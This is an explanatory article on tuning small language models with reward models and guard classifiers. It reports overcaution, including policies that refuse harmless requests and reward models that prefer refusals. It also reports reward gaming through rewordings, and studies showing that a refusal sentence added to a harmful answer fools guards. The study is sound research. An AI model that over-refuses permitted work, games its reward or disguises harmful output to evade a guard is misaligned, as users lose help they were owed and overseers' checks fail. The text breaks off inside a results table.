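# Balancing helpfulness and harmlessness in small language models with reward models and guard classifiers

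## The trade-off and the parts of the training system

Small language models, here meaning models of up to a few billion parameters, can run on a phone or laptop without a connection to a data centre. Before releasing such a model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means they train an already fluent model further so that it answers ordinary requests well and declines dangerous ones. Either aim is easy to reach alone. A model could avoid all harm by refusing every request, but it would be useless. If it answered every request, it would nearly always be useful but would occasionally give someone instructions for a weapon. To balance the two aims, researchers score answers automatically with a reward model, which rates how good an answer is, and a guard classifier, which estimates how likely the answer is to be unsafe.

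### Helpfulness, harmlessness and over-refusal

Helpfulness is the degree to which an answer gives users what they asked for. Harmlessness is the degree to which it avoids causing or enabling harm, such as abuse or practical help with a crime. Neither word has a sharp definition in the literature. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) deliberately left both to the intuition of the crowdworkers who compared answers. More recent experiments often use a large language model to grade answers on a written scale. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026), which introduces a fine-tuning method called Boundary Guidance, used GPT-4.1 to grade helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harmfulness from 0 to 3. A flat refusal gets the lowest mark on both scales, so it counts as harmless but unhelpful.

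Training a language model only for helpfulness or only for safety leaves it weak at the other. *Equilibrate RLHF* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model fine-tuned only on helpfulness data tends to comply when a user asks how to make a homemade explosive, while a model fine-tuned only on safety data struggles to explain the greenhouse effect. Simply pooling the two datasets fixed neither problem in the paper's experiments.

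Over-refusal means refusing a request that the model could have answered safely. The usual trigger is a harmless request that looks like a harmful one. In an example from *Just Enough Shifts* (2025), a user asks how to kill someone in COD Mobile, a shooting game for phones, and the model replies that as an ethical AI agent it cannot give instructions to harm someone. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a running program. According to the same paper, safety training that raises the refusal rate on toxic prompts can also raise it on prompts that merely sound toxic. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the video-game question as the worked example in its grading prompt, so the meaning of the term has been fairly stable.

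Harmless and harmful terms can look very similar. Tan and colleagues contrast acetaminophen, the painkiller also known as paracetamol, with acetomorphine, which is heroin. A model that judges by the look of the word will treat the two alike and so be wrong about one of them.

In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, refusals of harmless requests fell sharply with a much smaller increase in compliance with harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) put example replies to harmful requests in the model's prompt. When the examples contained only a statement of refusal, the model complied with 58% and 65% of the requests in two sets of harmless questions that sound dangerous. When the examples gave only the reason for declining, it complied with 81% and 84%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 6% in one test set and rose from 1% to 6% in the other.

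### Policy, reward model, guard and compound system

Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs and uses the scores to determine which outputs to encourage. The model being trained is called the policy, which here is the language model that writes the answers. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score *u*, which is higher for answers that people would prefer. The guard is a separate classifier that labels a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe. The label depends on the unsafe probability *t*, which runs from 0 to 1. The value of *t* at which the label changes, usually 0.5, is the decision boundary.

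A guard can also keep working after deployment. The policy writes an answer *y* to the prompt *x*, and the guard classifies the pair before the user sees anything:

$$
\text{shown to the user} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } t(x,y) < 0.5 \\ \text{a fixed refusal} & \text{if } t(x,y) \ge 0.5 \end{cases}
$$

Ball and Haupt call this pairing of policy and guard a compound system. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement as one in which the user gets the refusal with probability *t* and the original answer otherwise.

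When a guard screens a policy's answers, either one can cause over-refusal, because the policy may decline to answer or the guard may block a good answer. A harmful answer has to get past both the policy's training and the guard to reach the user. Ball and Haupt therefore grade the output of the whole system, and they give every blocked answer the best mark for harmlessness and the worst for helpfulness.

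A guard can serve as a training signal, as a filter, or as both. A developer who runs a guard alongside a model without changing the model's weights uses it only as a filter. Alfarra and colleagues at Qualcomm AI Research used a guard only for training. They learned a short sequence of vectors, typically 100, that goes in front of every user prompt. Training pushed the model to keep giving its own answer if the guard rated that answer safe, and to give a fixed refusal if the guard rated it unsafe. The method needs prompts but no human labels, and the guard is no longer needed after training.

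Ball and Haupt use the same guard in training and in deployment because they think a policy should learn to work with the particular filter it will face. They acknowledge that if the guard is confidently wrong about some kind of harm, training may produce more of that kind, and a filter built from the same guard will let it through. They leave open what happens when the guard in deployment differs from the guard in training.

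### One training step

Ball and Haupt use the scores to update the policy through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. The Chinese company DeepSeek later used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes.

A step starts with one prompt, to which the policy writes a group of *G* different answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per prompt, Ball and Haupt 8. Each answer gets a reward *r*. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

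$$
A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}
$$

The result, *A*, is the answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens (words or pieces of words) in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability very far in one update.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy generates four answers to the prompt about the Python process. Two explain the command and get a reward of 3, and the other two refuse and get 1. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the explanations have an advantage of +1 and the refusals −1. Training therefore shifts the policy towards explaining. On a prompt about explosives, a reward that favours declining would shift it towards refusal in the same way.

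Only comparisons within the group matter here, so adding 10 to all four rewards would change nothing. Dividing by the standard deviation also exaggerates trivial differences, so rewards of 2.01 and 1.99 would give the same advantages as 3 and 1. If all the answers get exactly the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) connects with policies whose answers have lost their variety. This is a real hazard in safety training, because a policy that has drifted into refusing everything produces groups with no helpful answer to reinforce.

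Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older alternative to GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the prediction of a value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and is trained alongside it. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory a value model would need. Both methods commonly include a KL penalty, a term that grows as the policy's output probabilities diverge from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. PPO recipes for language models normally subtract this penalty from the reward, whereas *DeepSeekMath* adds it directly to the training loss.

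### The tension that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness data separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with text tasks and picked the better of two answers. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* answer. The first batch held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

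Reward models trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other, so what they had learned about good answers was misleading there. Training on a mixture of the two fixed much of this problem. But when the researchers then used such scores to train policies with PPO, many of the early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. They would recommend therapy to any user who expressed displeasure.

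They concluded that these policies had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. One such policy's scores on provocative prompts were at the extreme upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its scores on ordinary requests were unremarkable. Bai and colleagues did not find this surprising, because a policy can do very well on provocative prompts just by learning to recognise them and reply "I can't answer that." Refusing is therefore easier to learn than helping, which takes a different skill for nearly every request.

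They also blamed their own data. Crowdworkers had picked the worse answer, so the harmlessness set mostly showed what to avoid. It had little information about what an excellent reply to a harmful request would be, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. The result therefore reflects both a general difficulty and the quirks of one dataset, and later work supports the general difficulty. Tan and colleagues added growing amounts of safety data to about 260,000 general examples and trained Qwen2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on each mixture. General ability tended to fall as the safety share rose, and safety itself did not improve steadily.

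The choice of safety examples seems to matter more than their number. Tan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 14,000 selected safety examples, and it responded safely to 90% of a set of difficult real-world prompts, compared with 78% for a standard method with 60,000 examples. They also changed the training method, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the data alone. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) penalizes refusals of harmless prompts more directly. The reward on these prompts is the average of a reward model's score and a score from GPT-5-mini, which checks whether the answer is a refusal.

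### Why small models are a separate case

A small model has less capacity for learning to tell paracetamol from heroin while staying good at everything else. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EASE*, treat small models separately because refusal training often lowers performance on general tasks, and this loss matters most when a model has little capacity. Bai and colleagues had earlier found that their smaller models got worse on standard language tests after training, while those with 13 and 52 billion parameters mostly improved. They cautioned that nearly all of their comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models and may have been poorly suited to the small ones.

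Small models also tend to be less safe to begin with. Shi and colleagues cite findings that some fail to resist even direct harmful requests. In Ball and Haupt's tests, before any fine-tuning, the guard blocked 178 answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 33 from the 14-billion-parameter version. This may be partly due to how developers make small models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compared 32 models from 3 to 235 billion parameters, found that distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, may systematically weaken safety. *SAFESHIELD* (2026) notes that compressing a model to fit a device may also alter its safety behaviour. Anyone who can download the weights can also undo the safety training by further tuning.

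All of this makes a filter attractive, but filters are hardest to fit on a phone. The guard in Ball and Haupt's main experiment has 8 billion parameters, sixteen times as many as their smallest policy. Alfarra and colleagues estimate that running a model with a guard takes roughly twice the resources of running the model alone. The user also has to wait, because the guard cannot classify an answer until the model has finished it. Guards can be smaller, however. Alfarra and colleagues used a guard of 1 billion parameters to train policies of 1 to 3 billion, and their learned vectors added less than 1% to memory use and less than 10% to computation.

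The device's limits matter less during training, because the reward model and guard can run on a server instead of on the device. They also spare developers some human labelling. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026), a study of models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, describes such labelling as expensive and hard to adapt from one model to another. Ball and Haupt trained even their half-billion-parameter policy against an 8-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter guard on a single data-centre GPU. However, they also used the guard as a filter during evaluation, so their scores measure the policy and guard together. A phone running only the fine-tuned policy would not have that filter.

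## How a reward model and a guard classifier score an answer

The score *u* and the unsafe probability *t* both come from language models that developers have retrained to judge text. A reward model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, while a guard learns from single examples with a label such as safe or unsafe. The two numbers therefore differ in meaning, scale and the kinds of errors they contain.

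### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models learn from comparisons because annotators then need no shared marking scale. A preference pair consists of a prompt *x*, the answer that the annotator chose, *y_w*, and the answer that the annotator rejected, *y_l*. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer the chosen answer:

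$$
P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(u(x,y_w) - u(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}
$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability, known as the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$
L = -\log \sigma\big(u(x,y_w) - u(x,y_l)\big)
$$

If both answers have the same score, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is 2 points ahead, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it is 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training strongly raises its score relative to the rejected answer's.

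The formula uses only the gap between the scores, so *u* has no natural zero. A reward model could score every answer to one question around 20 and every answer to another around −3 and still fit the comparisons perfectly. Comparing *u* therefore makes sense only between answers to the same prompt, which is how GRPO uses it. *u* also has no natural maximum, because the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens.

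The comparisons are noisy. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected about 360,000 of them in *BEAVERTAILS*, and crowdworkers agreed with one another 62% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 61% of the time on which was less harmful.

Ball and Haupt's reward model is one of eight that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained with the Bradley-Terry loss alone in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets. Human annotators checked a small part using search engines and other tools, and language models then labelled far more pairs, guided by similar human-checked examples. Liu and colleagues kept about 26 million pairs. The 8-billion-parameter version that Ball and Haupt used was also trained on discarded pairs, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped.

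Checking the data seems to have mattered more than its volume. In an early version of the data, 12 million extra unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model. In a separate test of the first round, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average benchmark score, while human checking added 2.3. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the series to score answers to harmless prompts.

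### One score for helpfulness and harmlessness

A reward model has to combine helpfulness and harmlessness into one score, and earlier models had trouble with this. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested 19 of them on about 3,200 prompts from real users. The models had to pick the better answer, as determined by GPT-4's scores. Among the ten strongest models, those that ranked high on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness, with a rank correlation of −0.57. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on helpfulness, picking the best of several answers 71% of the time, but scored only 52% on harmlessness.

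This correlation probably overstates the conflict. Several of the ten were general chatbots acting as judges, and Zhou and colleagues note that such models sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety rules. Including only top models also makes a negative correlation more likely, since a model that is weak on one quality needs to be strong on the other to rank that high. Llama2-70b-chat, at the bottom of the leaderboard, was poor at both.

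A year later, the 8-billion-parameter reward model that Ball and Haupt used scored 86.2% for helpfulness and 86.6% for harmlessness on the same benchmark. The smallest model in the series scored 68.4% and 69.1%. These are the developers' own figures, but they suggest that the two abilities can improve together with better data and larger models.

Small reward models can still favour refusals too strongly. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) tested several built on GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models. One of its tests, XSTest, contains both harmful questions and harmless ones that sound dangerous. The reward models were right on 97% to 100% of the items that called for a refusal, but on only 3% to 8% of those that called for an answer. A model that always preferred the refusal would score 100% and 0%, so these reward models had learned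 little more than to prefer refusals, and a policy that maximised their scores would learn to refuse.

Limited capacity may be part of the problem. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, trained a 400-million-parameter model on chat, reasoning and safety together. It chose the better answer in 71% of chat comparisons and 79% of safety comparisons, whereas separate chat and safety models of the same size reached 79% and 89%. Pan's models take both answers together and pick the better one instead of giving each a score *u*, but the learning task is much the same.

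### How a guard computes the unsafe probability

Many current guards are generative, which means that the guard is a language model that writes its verdict as text. Its input contains instructions, a list of forbidden kinds of content and the conversation to check. At the point where the verdict begins, the model computes a number called a logit for every token it could write next. The unsafe probability compares the logits of the two possible verdicts and ignores all other tokens:

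$$
t = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{safe}}}} = \sigma(\ell_{\text{unsafe}} - \ell_{\text{safe}})
$$

*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) uses these two logits for models that check both images and text, and classifies an input as unsafe if its score is 0.5 or higher. Ball and Haupt say only that they used the output probabilities of Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard from Meta.

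The function σ is the same one as in the Bradley-Terry formula. The score *u* has not gone through σ, whereas *t* is the output of σ and so always lies between 0 and 1. A logit gap of 2 gives a *t* of 0.88, a gap of 5 gives 0.993 and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. Once the gap is large in either direction, further differences between answers barely change *t*.

### Classifying the prompt, the answer or both

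A guard that reads only the prompt estimates whether the user is asking for something harmful. It can stop a request before the policy writes anything, but it also blocks requests that the policy would have handled well. For example, the policy might have answered a question about a dangerous drug with a warning and a helpline number.

A guard that reads only the answer misses the context the prompt provides. "Yes, you can mix those" is harmless if the question was about flour and sugar, but dangerous if it was about bleach and ammonia. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports this problem with short replies of agreement, whose safety depends entirely on the prompt.

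Ji and colleagues therefore argued for judging the question and answer as a pair. Their annotators labelled a pair safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from financial crime to animal abuse. A harmful question with a responsible answer could thus count as safe. Ball and Haupt's *t*(*x*, *y*) also measures the answer in light of the prompt.

### "Controversial" answers and differing safety policies

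Guards also differ in what they count as unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", they have a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the application's rules. Controversial content counts as unsafe in strict mode and as safe in loose mode.

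To find such items, the team split its training data in half. On each half it trained one guard that leaned towards "unsafe" and another that leaned towards "safe", by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. The two guards then labelled the other half, and wherever they disagreed, the item became controversial. (The report contradicts itself on which proportion makes a guard stricter.)

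The third label helps most where datasets follow different rules. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are unsafe with the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. On prompts from the Aegis dataset, the 4-billion-parameter guard scored 90.9 in strict mode and 75.3 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it scored 67.9 in strict mode and 80.2 in loose mode. A version with only two labels scored between the two modes on both datasets, at 86.1 and 70.2. The report's headline averages use the better mode for each dataset, which can only be chosen when the correct labels are known.

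Disagreement was greater for prompts than for answers. The Qwen team suspects that some datasets allow borderline prompts on the assumption that the answer will be safe, whereas others are meant to stop any risk at the start. People also disagree, and Ji and colleagues' crowdworkers gave the same safe or unsafe label about 82% of the time.

These differences matter more when a guard supplies a reward. A developer can later replace a filter whose unsuitable rules block some good answers, but a policy trained with the same guard learns to avoid those answers altogether. Qwen3Guard's categories include copyright violation and false information about governments or historical events, so a policy trained against it may learn different habits from one trained against a guard without those categories. The developer also has to choose a mode in advance. For one version of Qwen3-4B's safety training,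 the Qwen team gave no reward for controversial answers, which amounts to strict mode.

### Calibration of the unsafe probability

A guard is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among answers with a *t* of about 0.8, for instance, roughly 80% should really be unsafe. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

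$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|
$$

Here *n_b* is the number of predictions in bin *b*, *N* is the total, and confidence is the larger of *t* and 1 − *t*. A guard that is 95% confident on average but right 80% of the time has an error of at least 15 percentage points.

Guards have tended to be overconfident. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024), even two of the better-calibrated guards had average calibration errors above 10%, and several guards made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, a widely used 7-billion-parameter guard, were among the best at telling safe from unsafe content, but their confidence was less reliable. LLaDA-Guard, which the same paper introduces, had the lowest average calibration error, at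 8.75%.

Guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict can produce scores with almost no gradation. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared two guards for images and text. The one that gave only a label had a calibration error of 4.3%. The one that reasoned first had 99.8% of its scores at practically 0 or 1, presumably because the written reasoning already determines the verdict. A reward based on such a *t* is effectively binary.

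Llama Guard 2's scores in Ball and Haupt's experiment were also mostly extreme. Before any fine-tuning, *t* was below 0.1 or above 0.9 for 80% to 93% of the policies' answers to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into misbehaving. For ordinary requests, the share was 99% or 100%. Extreme scores can be correct, since most ordinary answers really are safe, but they mean that *t* often barely separates the answers in a group.

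Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides the logit gap by a constant *T* before applying σ. A *T* above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5. In the comparison of image guards, temperature scaling cut the label-only guard's calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. It never moves an answer across the 0.5 boundary, so a filter that uses this boundary would behave as before, but a reward that depends on the value of *t* would change. *UniGuard* (2026) also tests contextual calibration, which can change verdicts. The developer gives the guard a meaningless input such as "N/A" and corrects for any bias towards one verdict.

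*Guarding the Meaning* found that rewording an answer while keeping its meaning could change the safety score a guard classifier gave it, and that smaller guards were less consistent. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on a guard's scores can therefore learn to use wordings that score higher but are no safer.

### Why refusal wording can make a harmful answer look safe

A guard classifier may favor refusals because of its training data. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two guard training datasets in *When Refusal Looks Safe*. In WildGuardMix, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts were refusals, and all of them were labeled "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labeled "harmful". Developers often get their harmless examples from models that refuse and their harmful ones from models without safety training, so a guard could learn to treat an apology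 as a sign that an answer is safe.

To test this, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful answers from WildGuardMix's test set and added one refusal sentence to each, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three such sentences and counted how often at least one of them changed a guard's correct verdict of "harmful" to "unharmful". The table shows the results with the sentence at the start of the answer.

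| Guard | Training data | Harmful answers that slipped through after the change |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 6.0% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% |
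| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | based on Aegis2 | 4.9% |

WildGuard caught 67% of the harmful answers on their own, but only about 30% when the right refusal sentence was added. Neutral additions, such as "The capital of France is Paris," changed its verdict on fewer than 1% of the answers. For the two Nemotron guards, the refusal sentences had little more effect than the neutral ones. These guards' training data includes safe answers that explain a danger or offer an alternative instead of just refusing. This fits the idea that training data causes the sensitivity to refusal sentences, although the guards differ in other ways too.

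More complete refusals had a stronger effect. Adding "I cannot." made WildGuard misjudge 5% of the answers, compared with 21% for "I cannot fulfill your request." and 38% for a version that also apologised. The smaller guard in each family was generally more vulnerable. Feng and colleagues cut the average rate of these errors across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4% without retraining, by switching off a small share of each guard's internal components, and ordinary accuracy was almost unchanged.

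A guard with this weakness, if used to train a policy, would give a good reward to an answer that apologises and then explains how to build the bomb. GRPO would then reinforce any such answer the policy wrote. Feng and colleagues edited finished answers and did not train a policy, so their experiment does not show how often this would happen. They did not test Llama Guard 2.

### The difference in scale

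Even when *u* and *t* are both accurate, they are hard to add together, because *u* can vary by many points between answers while *t* can vary by at most one. In one of the rewards for Qwen3-4B, the Qwen team lowered the helpfulness score of any unsafe answer to −10 or less. A penalty equal to *t* would be too small to do this.

Suppose a dangerous answer has a *u* of 3 and a *t* of 0.95, and a safe one has a *u* of 1 and a *t* of 0.05 (these numbers are invented). Subtracting *t* from *u* gives 2.05 for the dangerous answer and 0.95 for the safe one, so training would favour the dangerous answer even though the guard classified both correctly. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, but this does not help because it keeps the answers in the same order.

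## Combining the two scores by a weighted sum or a constraint

The simplest way to correct for the difference in scale is to multiply the guard's output by a weight λ, large enough to affect the total, and add the result to the reward model's score. Alternatively, the developer can maximise helpfulness alone and set a limit on harm. Training under a limit usually involves a λ too, but the algorithm, not the developer, adjusts it.

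### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks how many paracetamol tablets one may take in a day, and the policy writes four answers. The table gives invented scores for each answer, and the last three columns show the combined reward for three values of λ:

$$
r = u + \lambda(1 - t)
$$

| Answer | *u* | *t* | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the daily limit and a warning | 6 | 0.30 | 6.70 | **13.0** | 76 |
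| B: stays vague | 2 | 0.10 | 2.90 | 11.0 | 92 |
| C: refuses | −4 | 0.02 | −3.02 | 5.8 | **94** |
| D: confidently states an unsafe dose | 7 | 0.85 | **7.15** | 8.5 | 22 |

The answer with the highest combined score depends on λ. With λ = 1, the unsafe dose (D) scores highest, because the guard's correct verdict lowers its score by less than a point. The good answer scores highest with λ = 10, the vague answer between λ = 20 and λ = 75, and the refusal with λ = 100.

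The right weight also depends on the reward model. If another reward model spread the scores of the same four answers ten times as far apart, λ = 10 would favour the unsafe dose. If it spread them a tenth as far apart, λ = 10 would favour the refusal. A developer who changes the reward model therefore has to search for the weight again.

Even a weight that ranks the right answer first can give poor training signals for the others. At λ = 10, the GRPO advantages are +1.27 for A, +0.53 for B, −0.40 for D (the unsafe dose) and −1.40 for C (the refusal), so training would discourage the refusal more than three times as strongly as the unsafe dose. Qwen3-4B's training prevents this by capping unsafe answers at −10.

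### Safe RLHF: a limit on the average cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) lets the developer choose a limit on harm instead of a weight. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a policy with a reward model built from human comparisons. The policy in this paper was Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters.

The first step was to collect separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers labelled each question-answer pair as safe or unsafe, using the 14 categories of harm from Ji and colleagues, then ranked several answers to the same prompt twice, once for each quality. In the paper's example, a detailed reply to "How to become a serial killer" ranks higher for helpfulness, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks ranks higher for harmlessness. Workers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness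 and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

From these judgements Dai and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models. The reward model *R* learned from the helpfulness rankings with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The cost model *C* learned from the harmlessness rankings, with a higher cost for the more harmful answer, and its loss has two extra terms for the safety labels:

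$$
L_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_h) - C(x,y_s)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y_h)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_s\,C(x,y_s)\big)
$$

Here *y_h* is the more harmful answer and *y_s* the less harmful one. Each *s* is +1 if the crowdworkers labelled that answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it harmless. The extra terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, which gives the cost a meaningful zero that the Bradley-Terry loss alone cannot provide. These terms also make *C* resemble the logit gap inside a guard, so σ(*C*) is roughly the probability that the answer is unsafe, and a cost of 0 corresponds to a *t* of 0.5.

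The policy then had to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost within a limit:

$$
\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0
$$

The limit on the average cost is −*d*, which was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. Dai and colleagues would have preferred to require a cost of at most 0 for every possible answer, but they limited the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce a limit on every answer.

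To enforce the limit, they used a Lagrange multiplier, which is a weight that changes during training. At any given moment the policy trains on *R* − λ*C*, a weighted sum like the one in the paracetamol example. The algorithm also keeps updating λ:

$$
\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C
$$

In the first round, λ started at 1 and the learning rate α was 0.01. One update then raises λ to about 1.05 if the average cost is 5 above the limit, or lowers it to about 0.95 if the average cost is 5 below. The weight on safety therefore grows while the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks once the policy is within it.

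Dai and colleagues repeated the whole process three times. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model to find new prompts that it handled badly. Crowdworkers labeled 53% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Human judges also compared the models' answers in pairs. On the resulting Elo ratings, a system also used in chess, the final model scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. A model with some earlier safety training would have less to gain, because it would give fewer harmful answers to begin with.

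Dai and colleagues also trained policies with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost, and GPT-4 compared these policies with Alpaca-7B. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still fell short of Safe RLHF.

In theory, a fixed weight should be able to do as well as the changing λ in Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the best policy under an average limit is also the best policy for one particular fixed λ. This holds if the objective includes a KL penalty and some policy stays strictly within the limit. The advantage of Safe RLHF may therefore come from changing λ as the policy improves, or the best fixed weight may lie between the seven that Dai and colleagues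 tried.

### What an average limit permits

The paracetamol example shows how a policy can obey an average limit and still do harm. Converting each *t* back into a logit gap gives costs of −0.85 for A, −2.20 for B, −3.89 for C and +1.73 for D. If this is the only prompt and the limit on average cost is 0, the policy with the highest average reward gives answer A to about two-thirds of users and answer D, which contains the unsafe dose, to about one-third. Its average cost is exactly 0 and its average reward is 6.3, compared with 6 for a policy that always gives A.

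Tightening the limit to −3 removes the unsafe dose, but the best policy then gives vague answers about half the time and refuses the other half. Choosing the limit is therefore as delicate as choosing the weight.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem across different prompts and calls it safety compensation. If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the policy satisfies a limit of 0, although the second answer is unsafe. The extra credit for extreme caution is hard to justify, because costs of −5 and −10 correspond to unsafe probabilities of about 0.007 and 0.00005. Both answers are almost certainly safe, yet the one with the lower cost can offset twice as much harm in other answers.

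To test this, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training it with a limit on average cost did not make it safer. In another experiment, Safe RLHF lowered the average cost of the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model to −6.9, well within the limit, but the cost model still rated 23% of its answers unsafe.

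A limit on a guard's average *t* would make it harder for safe answers to offset harmful ones, because *t* cannot fall below 0. If the average *t* is at most 0.05, no more than one answer in ten can have a *t* of 0.5 or higher. With *C*, which has no lower bound, a few extremely cautious answers can offset any number of mildly harmful ones.

### Penalising each unsafe answer

Peng and colleagues' remedy is to count only the positive part of each cost, an operation called rectification:

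$$
\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}
$$

Rectification penalises unsafe answers without rewarding safe ones for being even safer. In the paracetamol example, only D's reward changes, to 7 − 1.73λ, while A, B and C keep their 6, 2 and −4. A therefore has the highest reward for any λ above 0.58, and the refusal never does. This makes choosing a weight much easier, provided the cost model puts each answer on the correct side of the boundary. If it had wrongly given A a *t* of 0.6, a large enough λ would give the vague answer the highest reward.

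Peng and colleagues' algorithm splits each training batch into safe answers, which have a cost of 0 or less, and unsafe ones. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe answers for reward minus cost multiplied by a weight, λ. The updates to λ use a rectified cost, which counts negative values as 0, so λ can never fall, and Peng and colleagues set a maximum for it.

They trained two policies with the 7-billion-parameter reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. The table compares the results with Safe RLHF. The change in reward is relative to the starting model.

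| Policy | Method | Change in reward | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | starting model | – | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
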